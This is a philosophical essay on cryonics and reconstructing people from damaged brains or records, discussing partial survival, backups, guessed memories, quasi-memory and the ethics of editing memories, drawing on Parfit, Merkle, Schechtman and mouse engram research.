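However, someone can reject a sudden drop without accepting the proportional account. Suppose that reconstructions below 30 percent are worth 0, those above 70 percent are worth 1, and the value rises steadily in between. Then no one of the translator's 10,000 features makes a difference of more than 0.00025. On this rule, option A is worth 1 and is better than option B. If the value rises from 60 to 90 percent instead, A is worth only a third and B is better. Both rules are gradual, but they give opposite rankings of the translator's two options, as the two thresholds did.

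If the value falls from 1 to 0 over 10,000 lost features, at least one of those losses must lower it by 0.0001 or more.

One can also treat likeness as a matter of degree and survival as yes or no. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, do this with Reid's general, who may have lost all of the boy's identity in the graded sense, although nobody thinks he was slowly dying. When surgeons remove half of a patient's brain to treat epilepsy, doctors and families say that the patient survived, without describing the survival as partial.

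This is good evidence about how people use the word "survive", but a threshold account still needs some way to count what a surviving patient has lost.

### Restoration from an old backup

When a company restores someone from an old backup, the loss is easiest to describe as a period of missing time. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Schwitzgebel (2026) imagines a conscious AI neighbour, Shriya, who pays for a backup every year. She dies in a parachuting accident, and a week later a new Shriya arrives, restored from a copy five months old. It seems to her that she fell asleep in March and woke up in August, and she will have to retake her knitting course.

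Schwitzgebel asks whether Shriya, restored from an old backup, has died or has undergone something more like amnesia. If the backup was made ten years earlier, she would come back as a woman of twenty-five instead of thirty-five. If it was made when she was five, the restored child would probably grow into someone very different, and that would be much more like death. He suggests that death may be a matter of degree here, and that existing words and customs don't fit the case.

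Amnesia is a better comparison for restoration from a backup when the gap is short than when it is long. A patient who forgets ten years often keeps the skills, habits and character those years produced, but someone restored from a ten-year-old backup loses these too. The backup also brings back things the person had since lost. If the company restored the translator at sixty from a scan made at fifty, she might know phone numbers she had forgotten and resume a quarrel she had settled.

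The length of the gap is therefore only a rough guide. Losing the last day usually looks like forgetting, but that could be the day she and her sister reconciled. Losing a year would often be a serious injury. A lost decade might include a marriage and a new career, or might have changed her very little. On the proportional account, the extent of the loss depends on how many of her connections are missing, and how much they matter, at the moment she dies.

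In *The Age of Em*, his book about a future economy of brain emulations, the economist Robin Hanson describes an extreme case of short gaps. He predicts that most emulations will be temporary copies whose owners delete them after a short task. Hanson has compared the end of such a copy to a party that a guest doesn't remember. The guest hasn't died, and perhaps the copy doesn't die either, as long as another version with nearly the same mind carries on.

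Comparing the copy's end to a guest forgetting a party has some force, but the guest's brain keeps working through the night. A quarrel at the party might leave him wary of a friend without his knowing why, whereas nothing from the copy's last hours reaches the version that carries on. This difference is minor to someone who cares only about how much two minds share, but anyone who thinks survival requires a causal chain running forward from the person's last moments would conclude that the copy dies. The comparison also gets weaker as the copy lives longer. If the copy had lived apart for ten years and married, its husband would not regard its end as a loss of memory.

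Restoring someone from a backup also raises a puzzle about responsibility. Suppose Shriya committed a crime in July and was later restored from her March backup. Schwitzgebel thinks she might plausibly argue that nobody would blame a duplicate woken just after the backup for what the other Shriya did in July, and that her own case differs only in that she woke up later. But the same argument would work for a gap of one hour, so a criminal could escape blame by making a backup just before the crime and restoring it afterwards. A court would have good reason to resist the argument, even if it accepted that the restored Shriya remembered nothing. Schwitzgebel is readier to let the age of the backup matter for promises. Perhaps Shriya should keep a promise she made after the backup if the backup is five months old, but maybe not if it is five years old.

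None of this would much trouble Karnofsky, who writes in *What counts as death?* that he believes a new person replaces him at every moment. He cares about his future selves in roughly the way he cares about friends, because they have his personality and will carry on his relationships and projects. He would be fine with being vaporized and copied elsewhere. On this view, he would lose very little if he were restored from yesterday's backup. He would lose much more if the backup were ten years old, since he says his self of ten years ago feels like a different person.

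Karnofsky adds that he has probably changed enough to be "most of the way toward death" at least a few times already, so death seems less unprecedented to him. But his experience could equally suggest that losing most of one's connections isn't most of what makes death bad. Each time he changed, new friendships and projects replaced old ones, whereas after an ordinary death nobody is left to have new ones.

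### Flawed revival or none

*Imperfect Restoration*, a 2026 paper from the Cryonics Society, bases its case for cryonics on the value of the future an imperfectly restored patient could have. It criticises the assumption that organisations should keep patients frozen until someone can restore them perfectly. A man who loses decades of memories to amnesia is still the same person to the law and his family. Stroke patients may recover with altered personalities, and families go on caring for relatives with dementia. Doctors treat all of these people without first asking how much continuity remains.

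The paper argues that cryonics should follow the same standard. A patient might wake with fragmentary memories and a changed character, but this would still be far better than never waking. The test is whether the person who wakes is "a person worth restoring", which depends more on the capacity for experience, attachment and growth than on a perfect link with the past. The paper compares such a patient to a house remodelled after storm damage, which is still the same house.

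More takes a related but more cautious view in *Beyond Memory*. Someone revived without any memory of their past might still have their language, temperament and sense of humour, and More thinks this could be a meaningful degree of survival. He denies there is a sharp threshold, but says survival is worth wanting only if enough memory, disposition and character persist, so a promising future isn't sufficient.

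Stroke and amnesia patients, such as Clive Wearing, may have survived because their bodies and brains went on living. Their cases therefore offer little reassurance to someone whose brain the company will slice up. They are a closer comparison if surgeons instead thaw and repair her own brain.

Wiley and Koene would deny that taking someone apart makes any difference in itself. They compare scanning and copying a brain with replacing all its neurons at once, and then compare that with replacing them slowly. Every procedure can end in exactly the same physical brain, so they argue that it is a mistake to say only the slow one preserves the person. Even if they are right, all the procedures might preserve the person or none might. They also exclude flawed copies from their argument, so it can't show how much damage a copied person could survive.

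A more serious problem is that being worth reviving doesn't make someone the original. A newborn baby is worth saving, and nobody infers that the baby is someone who died earlier. The paper says that a clone would be extremely close to being the person cloned, but a clone is no more the original than an identical twin is. Elsewhere the paper distinguishes a restored patient from a clone, but a test based only on the future can't explain that distinction, because a clone has as much capacity for experience and growth as anyone else.

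Such a test would also favour the wrong backups. Suppose the company could restore the translator at five, with a child's body and seventy-five years ahead of her, or at fifty-nine, with twenty-five years ahead. If her future were all that counted, the childhood backup would be the better choice, although it contains almost nothing she cared about when she died. McMahan, in *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account*, similarly thinks there is a stronger reason to save a thirty-year-old who would live another forty years than someone who has only just begun to exist and would live for eighty.

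McMahan also distinguishes benefits to people who already exist from the benefit of coming into existence. Saving a sixty-year-old stranger who will live to eighty adds twenty years of good life. So does arranging for someone to be born who will live to eighty, instead of someone else who would live to sixty. Most people think the reason to save the stranger is stronger, because he would be worse off if he weren't saved. If the rebuilt woman isn't the translator, waking her is more like creating a new person. That could be worth doing and good for the woman herself, but a client who paid for it to save her own life wouldn't get what she paid for.

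Asking the rebuilt woman whether her reconstruction was worth doing wouldn't settle the question. McMahan describes a child who has spina bifida because of choices her mother made early in pregnancy. The condition shapes whom she meets and what she values, so as an adult she may reasonably prefer her actual life to an easier one without her partner and children. A woman rebuilt at 30 percent could be just as glad of her life, but her gladness would be very little evidence of how much the original had kept.

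The Cryonics Society's paper also cites the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, in which about 28 percent of physicians found it at least somewhat plausible that preservation could allow "some form of revival". The paper treats this as support for imperfect revival in particular. But the survey question, as quoted in the paper, covers both perfect and imperfect revival, so we can't tell from the answers which kind the physicians had in mind.

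The paper's comparison with never waking is much stronger. On the proportional account, a 40 percent reconstruction is worth 0.4 to the translator, and staying dead is worth nothing. If survival requires more than 40 percent, she gains nothing from the reconstruction, but she also loses nothing unless it uses up her chance of a better one.

That last condition matters because a frozen patient can often wait. The paper favours waking people early, while they may still have living friends and a world they recognise. It points out that doctors wouldn't keep a coma patient of 1950 unconscious until 2025 if they could wake him, somewhat impaired, in 1970. But waiting might improve the reconstruction. Suppose the company can keep 70 percent of the translator now, or 90 percent in fifty years if she lasts that long in storage. Leaving aside the friends she might lose, on the proportional account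 she should wait if her chance of lasting is above about 78 percent. With a threshold of 50 percent she should wake now, while with a threshold of 80 percent she should wait however poor her chances are.

The Cryonics Society suggests that patients could specify in advance how close to perfect a restoration has to be, or sign a waiver that leaves the decision to the organisation. If the translator wrote "80 percent" on the form, she would be telling the organisation to refuse a 70 percent reconstruction, even if it was the only one anyone could ever offer her.

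## Filling gaps with inferred or invented material

A company that can recover only 70 percent of the translator could fill the gaps before waking her. Suppose one gap is her memory of the speech at her wedding. The company could get the missing material from four sources.

- It could read the memory from surviving traces, if the tissue is intact enough to allow only one interpretation.
- It could infer the memory from damaged traces. For example, a broken nerve fibre might have led to either of two cells, and the rebuilder has to decide which.
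- It could infer the memory from outside records, such as her diary or her sister's letters.
- It could copy the part from an average human, so that she seems to remember the sort of speech people usually hear at weddings.

Copying from an average human is sometimes harmless. The circuits that control breathing are much the same in everyone, so a standard version would probably do the translator no harm. But if a standard wedding speech filled a gap in her memory, she would seem to remember something nobody ever said to her.

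These sources also mix. The rebuilder has to use general knowledge of brains to decide where a broken fibre led, and relies on it more as the damage gets worse.

### Merkle's code-breaking proposal

Merkle (1994), in *Cryonics, Cryptography, and Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, treats revival as a problem in code-breaking. The healthy brain is the original message, which injury and freezing have scrambled, and the rebuilder has to work backwards to recover it. He proposes doing this by maximum-likelihood estimation, a statistical method. For each candidate original state s, the rebuilder calculates P(d | s), the probability of finding damage d if s had been the original, and then picks the state with the highest probability.

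His model is an attack on rotor machines, the cipher machines of the Second World War. Each rotor is a disc whose 26 internal wires turn each letter into some letter of the alphabet. There are more than 10⁷⁹ ways to wire three rotors, too many to try. Instead, the code-breaker starts with probabilities for each connection, such as a 40 percent chance that A leads to C and a 60 percent chance that it leads to E. The code-breaker makes one connection slightly more probable, deciphers the message again, and checks whether the result looks more like English, in which some letters are much more common than others. If it does, the code-breaker keeps the change and tries another. A small computer could solve three rotors this way in the late 1970s.

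Merkle would do the same with a brain. A future scanner would record the position of nearly every atom, and a computer would list the possible connections with a probability for each. The computer would then simulate the brain and test it. If the simulated visual cortex responded to a moving line in a way no healthy cortex does, the computer would adjust the connections until the response improved. Merkle thinks this can work because brains are highly redundant. A baby's brain starts with rough wiring and corrects it using its own patterns of activity.

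This is a promising way to recover what healthy brains have in common, but it helps much less with what is particular to one person. Researchers know roughly how a visual cortex should respond to a moving line, but nobody knows how the translator's brain should respond when she is asked who spoke at her wedding. A brain that remembers her father speaking is as healthy as one that remembers her sister speaking. Other memories, such as a family joke about the speech, might settle who spoke. If they don't, the method produces what Merkle calls a structure "consistent with the original data", and there may be many such structures.

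Merkle also says that methods like this usually either succeed or fail completely. With a cipher, one wrong wire spoils letters throughout the message, so the code-breaker can tell there is a mistake. A wrong guess about the wedding would affect nothing else, so the translator could wake up healthy but mistaken about what happened there.

Critics have also questioned the comparison with ciphers. In a mailing-list message, *RE: Why Cryonics* (2000), the programmer Hal Finney called Merkle too optimistic. Finney argued that ciphers are designed to be reversible, whereas injury increases disorder and so loses information, and that nobody knows whether the loss is enough to destroy memory and personality. Hanson (2000), replying in the same thread, doubted that this objection was coherent. Leitl (2000) went further than Finney, saying that Merkle had misdescribed the damaged tissue and had assumed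 a process without random disturbance.

Leitl's point about randomness is not quite fair, because Merkle, who says that the laws of physics are reversible, also grants that random heat from outside disturbs a frozen brain. He compares this noise to a secret key that the code-breaker lacks, but the comparison is less reassuring than he suggests. Code-breakers usually succeed because a sender uses the same key for a lot of text. Nobody can break a code whose key is random, as long as the message and never reused, and heat noise is like such a key because it is new at every point in the tissue. Still, the noise destroys a memory only where it overwhelms every trace of it, so Finney's question about how much is lost remains open.

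### When the best guess is wrong

Suppose the damaged tissue leaves a 60 percent chance that the translator's sister gave the wedding speech and a 40 percent chance that her father did. If the rebuilder guesses the sister, it will be wrong four times in ten, but no other rule does better. If it chose at random, picking the sister 60 percent of the time, it would be right only 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52).

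With 100 independent gaps like this one, the rebuilder should expect about 40 errors. The chance of getting every gap right is 0.6¹⁰⁰, which is less than one in 10²². Even with evidence good enough to make each guess 99 percent certain, a rebuilder who makes 1,000 guesses should expect ten errors, and the chance of making none is about one in 23,000. Ten small errors would hardly threaten the translator's survival, but nobody would know which guesses were wrong.

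The errors may also be correlated. If all 100 guesses depend on whether her marriage was happy, there is a 60 percent chance that they are all right and a 40 percent chance that they are all wrong. The expected number of errors is still 40, but she now risks waking up with a false belief about whether her marriage was happy.

The state that best explains the damage is not always the most probable one. The probability of a state, given the damage, is proportional to P(d | s) × P(s), where P(s) is how probable the state was before anyone looked at the tissue. Suppose the damage is 1.5 times as likely given that the sister spoke as it is given that the father spoke. If both were equally probable beforehand, the probability is 60 percent for the sister and 40 percent for the father. But if fathers speak at weddings three times as often as sisters, the odds become 1.5 to 3, and the father is the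 better guess, at 67 percent.

Such general facts make the guesses more accurate, but they also make clients more alike. If the company had the same evidence about 100 women, it would give all of them a speech by their father, although about 33 had heard their sister. Choosing the speaker at random in proportion to the odds would preserve the variety but produce about 44 mistakes instead of 33.

The rebuilder has to connect a nerve fibre to something, but can leave a memory out. If a guess at a memory has a 60 percent chance of being right, guessing is better than leaving a gap only if a false memory is less than one and a half times as bad as a true one is good. That may hold for the menu at a wedding, but is much less likely to hold for whether a person's father ever apologised to her.

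### Burnt scrolls and damaged brains

In 2026, two writers on cryonics disagreed about whether recent success in reading ancient scrolls from a library in Herculaneum shows that this kind of recovery is realistic. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 turned the scrolls to charcoal, and for centuries people who tried to unroll them destroyed or damaged many. In 2023, the Vesuvius Challenge offered prizes for reading them unopened. Contestants used X-ray scans to separate the layers and machine learning to find the ink, and in 2024 three of them won the main prize for recovering long passages of Greek, apparently about pleasure.

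In *Reading the Unreadable*, Radomski (2026) compares reading the scrolls with Merkle's proposal. Scholars could not read the scrolls, but the information was still there. The regularities of Greek helped to recover it, since a model that produced gibberish was wrong and one that produced plausible Greek was more likely to be right. She accepts that a scroll is not a brain and that the Challenge doesn't prove cryonics will work.

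She also cites a 2026 preprint by Greg Fahy and colleagues on vitrification, which cools tissue into a glass-like solid without forming ice. They vitrified a man's brain about seven hours after his legal death and found largely intact cells and synapses in the samples they examined. Some of the researchers work for Alcor, a cryonics organisation, but the conditions were closer to those of a real cryonics case than in most laboratory work.

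In *Decompacting Identity*, the cryonics researcher Mike Darwin (2026) replies that the analogy has crucial limits. He argues that the scrolls "only" changed from one material to another and kept most of their structure, whereas a cryonics patient may have lost brain tissue to dementia, then suffered damage when the blood stopped flowing, then more damage from ice. In the early 1980s, Darwin and his colleagues froze cats after a period without blood flow and examined their brains after thawing. Some areas still had visible synapses, while others looked as if they had been through a blender. He suggests comparing the damage instead to writing on thin sheets of cold butter and then forcing them through a coarse sieve.

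Radomski and Darwin disagree less than they seem to, because Radomski's best evidence comes from a vitrified brain and Darwin is mainly worried about frozen ones. Darwin reports that only about 43 percent of Alcor's cases from 2000 to 2020 reached the concentration of protective chemicals considered necessary for vitrification, and about 23 percent had no such protection at all. The scroll analogy is reasonable for a well-preserved brain, but the butter analogy may be more accurate for many of the people already in storage.

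It is still unclear whether ice destroys the connections in a frozen brain. The images that show the worst damage come from thawed tissue, and some of that damage may have happened during thawing. Images of rabbit brains that were chemically fixed while still frozen suggest that ice may stretch connections without cutting them, although the resolution is too low to be sure. Darwin thinks experiments could settle this. One method would set the compressed tissue in a gel that swells evenly, so a microscope could show whether the membranes and synapses are still there.

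Neither writer says much about the risk of plausible invention, which matters more for brains than for scrolls. A model trained well enough on Greek could produce fluent sentences that were never on the papyrus, but scholars can check them against the ink in the scan. If the tissue behind a memory of a wedding is gone, the rebuilder can only supply a plausible wedding, with no original to check it against.

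### Correct guesses without a memory behind them

Suppose the rebuilder guesses correctly that the sister gave the speech. People can remember only their own experiences, in the ordinary sense of "remember", so nobody could say whether the rebuilt woman remembers the speech without first deciding whether she is the same person as the translator.

*Persons and Their Pasts* (Shoemaker 1970) introduced a wider term, quasi-memory, which avoids this problem. Parfit (1984) says a person has an accurate quasi-memory if she seems to remember an experience, someone had that experience, and her apparent memory depends causally on that experience in the right kind of way. In his example, surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. Jane has never been to Venice, but she now seems to remember lightning striking a bell tower and the funnel of a tugboat there. Paul saw this happen and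 has kept the newspaper report, so Jane's quasi-memory is accurate.

The causal condition separates a quasi-memory from a lucky match. Shoemaker considers dropping this condition, so that an apparent memory would only have to match something that somebody once experienced. A person could then learn almost nothing about the past from an apparent memory. An apparent memory of a stone rolling down a hill might match one person's view of a stone on the top half of one hill and another person's view of another stone on the bottom half of a different hill.

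Not every causal link between an event and later knowledge of it is enough for memory, either. Suppose you tell a friend about an event, forget it completely, and later hear about it from the friend. Your experience helped to cause what you now know, but Shoemaker denies that you remember the event. According to *Representing the past* (Robins 2016), the default view among philosophers today is that a memory trace has to sustain the connection between the event and the later memory.

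The translator could wake up with the same apparent memory of her sister's speech in three ways. If the rebuilder restores it from its trace, the speech caused the trace, the trace shaped the scan, and the scan shaped the new brain. If the rebuilder takes it from her diary, the speech is still part of the cause, but much as it would be if a friend had told her about it. The diary also contains only what she wrote down, so the rebuilder has to get her sister's tone of voice from somewhere else. If the rebuilder gives her a standard speech that happens to match the real one, the real speech played no part in causing the memory.

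If the father had spoken instead, the restored trace would have been different, and so would the diary, if she kept it honestly. The standard speech would have been the same, so it would have been false.

A guess from damaged tissue falls somewhere between these cases, and its probability does not show how much the translator's brain contributed. Suppose the rebuilder gives the sister a 60 percent chance after examining the tissue. If the chance would have been 50 percent without looking at the brain, the translator's own experience contributed a little. If it was already 60 percent because of what usually happens at weddings, the translator's brain contributed nothing, and a correct guess is luck.

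Parfit argues that any cause will do for what matters in survival. He compares an unusual cause with artificial eyes, which would be as good as natural ones if they gave a blind person the same experiences in response to the same light. He also imagines a treatment that rarely works but sometimes cures a disease completely. The treatment's unreliability doesn't make the few patients it cures any worse off. Similarly, if a reconstruction gave the translator back her past, it seems odd for her to complain that it might have failed.

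These examples support the restored trace well, the diary somewhat, and the lucky match much less. Artificial eyes are as good as natural ones because what the person sees depends on what is there. A device that always showed the same kitchen would not be an eye, even if its owner happened to be standing in that kitchen. The rare cure at least causes the recovery. One could still say that only the content matters, but then the translator would have as much reason to care about a stranger who resembled her by accident as about someone rebuilt from her own brain.

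The cause probably matters less for abilities than for memories, because a memory is supposed to be of a particular event. If the rebuilder gave her a standard ability to swim, she could swim, and few people would mind where the ability came from.

The philosopher Marya Schechtman has raised a different objection, which would apply even to a perfect trace. According to *Further thoughts on memory*, she holds that a memory's meaning depends partly on the rest of a person's psychology, so moving it into a different mind loses some of its content. The article disagrees, arguing that content depends on a person's relations to the world around them. If Schechtman is right, a rebuilder can't judge a restored memory by itself. For example, the sister's speech would mean less to a woman who had lost her affection for her sister, even if she remembered every word.

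### Rebuilding someone from records alone

In the extreme case, no brain is left. Chalmers considers rebuilding people from surviving records, including brain scans, genetic material, recordings, writings and other people's testimony. He thinks a superintelligent AI might be able to reconstruct much of a person from these, because human brains can vary only within limits. With detailed brain images and extensive video, it might come close to a copy that works just as the original brain did.

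Chalmers then asks whether a copy of Einstein made in this way would be Einstein. A pessimist would say that at best it is as if a copy of Einstein had survived, while an optimist would say that it is like Einstein waking from a long coma. Chalmers doesn't estimate the chance that the person survives, but he says that people's answers will probably follow their views about ordinary uploading. Those who think a person can survive as the copy made by a scan that leaves the brain unharmed will probably think a person can survive reconstruction too. Those who think survival requires the original to be gone may agree if the original is dead, and those who think no one survives either a destructive or a nondestructive scan will probably disagree.

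The kind of record used in a reconstruction seems to matter more than Chalmers allows when he suggests that much the same options apply whether the records are scans or something else. A scan copies the traces in a brain, while a biography reports what other people noticed. Someone who thinks memories need traces could accept reconstruction from the scan but reject reconstruction from the biography, even if the two produced identical brains.

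His question about Einstein also assumes that the copy is very close to the original. For someone who left only letters and photographs, making such a close copy is less likely than the copy preserving the person once it is made. If there were a 10 percent chance of getting close enough and a 50 percent chance that a close copy preserves the person, the overall chance would be 5 percent.

Records run out quickly even in projects much simpler than reconstructing a person. *His Name, Their Judgment* (2026) describes an AI persona that gives expert advice in a dead person's name, and points out that each new question can require an answer that goes beyond anything the person recorded. Somebody then has to decide how to extend the person's views. A woman rebuilt from her letters would face such questions within an hour of waking and, like a model built from a diary, could often give only invented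 answers.

### Telling her which memories are guesses

The rebuilt translator will probably trust her memories unless someone gives her a reason not to. Parfit notes that Jane can learn about Paul's past from her quasi-memories only if she knows roughly how she came to have them. People don't need to know this about ordinary memories. If the company says nothing, the translator will treat a guess about the wedding as something she heard, and she may contradict her sister about it or repeat it in court.

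This is a strong reason to tell her which memories are guesses. If 100 of them each have a 60 percent chance of being right, telling her lets her check the ones she cares about, though it doesn't make any of them true. It also limits what the rebuilder may do, because letting her believe a guess that the rebuilder knows is probably wrong would be close to deliberately giving her a false memory.

A single warning may not last. Parfit's climber presumably knew at first that his companion had told him about the shout, but years later he seemed to remember hearing it. *Remember You* (2026), a study of people who use deadbots, chatbots that imitate the dead, offers some indirect evidence. It found that users' authentic memories of the dead person eventually became intertwined with new ones that the AI had generated. These users were remembering someone else, so the finding may not carry over to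 a woman whose own memories include guesses. But it suggests that the company should give her a permanent list of the guesses she can return to.

The company could instead warn her by making the guessed memories feel different. Klein and Nichols, in *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity*, describe a patient whose memories were accurate but didn't feel like his own. They conclude that a memory's content and the sense that it is one's own come from separate parts of the mind. If so, a rebuilder might be able to supply the content without that sense. This warning would be harder to forget than a list, but it could leave her estranged from large parts of her life, including the parts the rebuilder had guessed correctly.

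A list is kinder and easier to correct. It can also record where each guess came from and how likely it is to be right, much as editors of damaged papyri bracket the letters they have supplied. It shouldn't include every guess, because a rebuilder makes some inference at almost every synapse, and ordinary memories contain mistakes that nobody marks. But it should include guesses about people she loves, promises she made and wrongs she suffered, even when they are 95 percent likely to be right. She might not want to read the list, and nobody should force her to, but she should know that it exists.

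If she reads it, she will probably take it to her sister first. But the rebuilder based many of its guesses on her sister's letters, so she and her sister may agree about the wedding only because both are relying on the sister's version.

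## Removing, altering and adding memories

A rebuilder that guesses at a damaged memory is still trying to match the original. It could also change an intact memory on purpose. Suppose the scan shows exactly what the translator remembered about a quarrel in which her sister called her selfish. Apart from copying it, the rebuilder could do four things.

- It could delete the memory, so that she has no idea the quarrel took place.
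- It could weaken the emotion, so that she remembers every word but no longer minds.
- It could change the content, so that she remembers her sister apologising the next morning, which never happened.
- It could add a false memory, such as a holiday the sisters took to make up, when they never went anywhere.

A deletion would look just like ice damage to the translator. She would need the rebuilder's notes to learn that it was deliberate.

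### False fear and reversed fear in mice

Neuroscientists have done simple versions of some of these things to mice by controlling the cells that hold the trace of a particular memory (its engram). Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, made mice afraid of a place where nothing bad had happened to them. They used engineered mice and a virus to make brain cells produce a light-sensitive protein if the cells were active during a new experience. An antibiotic in the food blocked this labelling, so the researchers could choose which experience to label.

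The mice first explored box A without the antibiotic. This labelled the cells in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, that responded to the box. The next day, with the antibiotic back in their food, the mice received foot shocks in a different box, B, while light from an implanted fibre reactivated the box A cells. When the mice were later returned to box A, they froze in fear. They showed no unusual fear in a third box, C. Mice that received the shocks without the light didn't become afraid of box A, and neither did mice whose labelled cells lacked the light-sensitive protein.

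This was closer to changing a memory's content than to inventing one from nothing, because the box and the shocks were both real and the experiment only linked them. Freezing shows that a mouse is afraid, but not what it seems to remember. The method also failed in CA1, another part of the hippocampus, where the groups of cells that responded to different boxes overlapped much more.

Recalling the false memory activated the amygdala, which is important for fear, much as recalling a real one did. Susumu Tonegawa, who led the work, told MIT News in *Neuroscientists plant false memories in the brain* that the brain recalls false and genuine memories by the same mechanism. If this is also true of people, the translator might be unable to tell by introspection which of her memories the rebuilder had invented.

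A year later, Redondo, Kim and colleagues reversed the emotion attached to a memory (*Bidirectional switch of the valence associated with a hippocampal contextual memory engram*, 2014). They labelled the cells that were active while male mice received shocks in a box. Two days later, the mice avoided the end of a chamber where light switched those cells on. The researchers then switched the cells on for twelve minutes while each mouse spent time with two females. After that, the light attracted the mice. The mice also froze less in the original box, although they had not been there since the shocks.

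The reverse procedure turned a pleasant memory into a frightening one. Neither change worked when the researchers labelled cells in the amygdala instead of the dentate gyrus. The results suggest that the brain stores the memory of a place partly separately from the feelings about it, so an editor might change how a memory feels without changing the facts in it.

### Memory modification in 2025 and 2026

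Newer work on animals is more precise. *Cell-type- and locus-specific epigenetic editing of memory expression*, from 2025, describes a tool that changes the chemical packaging of DNA at a single site in a mouse's engram cells. That change alone altered how strongly the mice showed a memory, and the researchers could reverse the effect. They tested only one site, in one brain region and one task, and only in males.

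Some recent studies also report erasing memories, including Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), whose *Extinction-restraint intervention eradicates fear memory encoded in BLA engram cells* describes erasing a fear memory held in the amygdala. But it is hard to show that a memory is gone and not just inaccessible. According to *How Fear Memory is Updated*, a 2025 review, researchers have used drugs to make animals forget a fear and then brought it back by activating the engram cells. Another review, *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (2026), lists a study that used light to recover adult mice's forgotten memories from infancy.

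A rebuilder working from a scan wouldn't have this problem, because it could leave the memory trace out of the new brain. It would still have to find the right trace and know what else the same cells were doing.

Nobody can edit a human memory with anything like this precision. Guevara and Muñoz (2026), in *Disembodied neurorights?*, list methods that researchers have tried in people, including magnetic stimulation to stop a fear memory from settling again after someone recalls it, and a drug to reduce fear of spiders. These methods mostly aim to weaken an emotion and leave the person knowing what happened. Controlling human brain cells with light has been limited to isolated clinical cases, and the one Guevara and Muñoz cite restored some sight to a blind patient. *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration* (2026) adds that the light also affects neighbouring cells unrelated to the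 memory.

Weakening an emotion may also weaken the memory. *Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report by the US President's Council on Bioethics, describes an experiment by Larry Cahill and colleagues with propranolol, a drug that blocks the effects of stress hormones. People watched slides with either a dull story or a tragic one. Those who took the drug before the tragic story found it very sad at the time, but two weeks later they remembered it no better than others remembered the dull one. People who heard the tragic story without the drug remembered much more.

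The Council also describes a small trial in which emergency patients took propranolol within six hours of a trauma, usually a car accident. After one month, they had fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress than other patients. After three months, the two groups had about the same symptoms, but the patients who had taken propranolol reacted less physically to reminders of the trauma. Researchers have since found such effects hard to repeat.

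### Why one deletion spreads

Deleting one memory affects others that depend on it. Suppose the translator's Portuguese husband left her after twenty years, and the rebuilder decides to spare her the pain by deleting her memories of the marriage.

The rebuilder could start by deleting a woman's memories of her husband, but he is in most of what she remembers from twenty years of her life. He drove her to her father's funeral and stood beside her there. If the rebuilder deletes every memory that includes him, she loses the funeral too. If it only cuts him out, it has to invent someone else who drove her, and removing him this way throughout would change the content of hundreds of other memories.

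She would still know that she had been married, since people often know facts about their lives without remembering the events, so the rebuilder has to delete that belief as well. She learned Portuguese to talk to her mother-in-law and later made her living from it. If she keeps the language, she needs some other explanation for knowing it, but if she loses it, she can't finish the book she was translating.

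Her character and her other relationships raise the same problem. The marriage left her careful with money and anxious when anyone comes home late, and without her memories of it she would still be anxious but not know why. She and her sister are close in large part because her sister took her in for the winter after her husband left. If the rebuilder keeps her memories of that winter unchanged, she will remember her sister comforting her but not what was wrong.

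How far the edits spread depends on how many further edits each one requires. If each requires r more on average, and r is less than 1, the expected total is 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r). Deleting one memory then leads to an average of two edits, including the deletion, if r is 0.5, and ten if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the repairs continue until the rebuilder runs out of connected memories or accepts some contradictions. For the memory of a bus timetable, r would be close to 0, but for memories of a twenty-year marriage it could easily be above 1 at first.

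The spread may be even wider if some memories guide behaviour in general. In *Hippocampal engrams configure prefrontal context representations to guide flexible decisions*, Julian, Kaminsky and colleagues (2026) trained mice to follow different rules in different settings. Reactivating the memory of one setting made the mice apply the whole rule for that setting, not just repeat one movement. If human memories work like this too, deleting one could change how someone behaves in situations the editor never considered.

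The rebuilder could instead delete the translator's memories of her husband and leave the contradictions, but she might then fill the gaps herself. Memory researchers broadly agree that people reconstruct the past when they remember it, and that their errors tend toward what was likely to have happened. Someone may remember a colleague at a meeting the colleague missed, because that colleague nearly always came. Similarly, the translator might gradually come to remember a Portuguese course she never took.

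Other people also make it hard to impose a false memory or keep painful knowledge from someone permanently, because they remember what happened and react to it, as a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics points out. The sister has letters about the divorce, and the rebuilder would have to persuade her to lie about it for the rest of her life.

The company could instead tell the translator the truth about the gap. But an honest explanation of why twenty years are missing would have to mention the marriage, so she would learn that she had a husband and that he left.

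### Truth, authenticity and responsibility

Most of the ethical debate is about people who choose to change their own memories. The President's Council on Bioethics was mainly worried about truth. It imagined someone who sees a murder and takes a drug to dull the memory. Because people judge past events partly by how it feels to remember them, this witness might come to think that the murder wasn't so terrible. The Council also thought that survivors of atrocities might have a duty to remember them for everyone else, but it admitted that this is unfair to the survivors and that nobody should force them to remember.

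Ordinary memory is unreliable, but some errors matter far more than others. In *Personal identity and mental time travel* (Schechtman, 2024), a used-car salesman who is having a bad day at work comforts himself by remembering how he won a championship for his home town. It doesn't matter if he has misremembered the team's shirts, but finding out that his team actually lost the game could crush him. The unreliability of ordinary memory therefore doesn't rule out objecting, on grounds of truth, to edits that falsify something as important as the result.

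In Schechtman's account, memory helps to make someone the person they are. She thinks theories like Parfit's miss something when they treat a memory as a copy of an experience, produced by the right kind of cause. When people remember a triumph or look forward to a holiday, they also borrow feelings from their past or future, and they can do so because they take the person who has those feelings to be themselves. She compares looking forward to a holiday to an advance on wages, and a happy memory to savings. She thinks this habit of treating a whole life as one's own is part of what makes someone a person who can answer for the past and plan for the future.

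In Schechtman's account, social practices, which follow the lives of human bodies, limit whose past a person can claim. Remembering an event with pride is therefore not enough to make it part of someone's life. Otherwise, anyone could become William the Conqueror by sincerely seeming to remember the Battle of Hastings. Schechtman leaves open how technology might change those practices, so her account does not settle whether the rebuilt woman could rightly claim the translator's past. It does explain why deleting a memory can take away more than information. The translator would lose something she could draw on for comfort or pride, or had to answer for.

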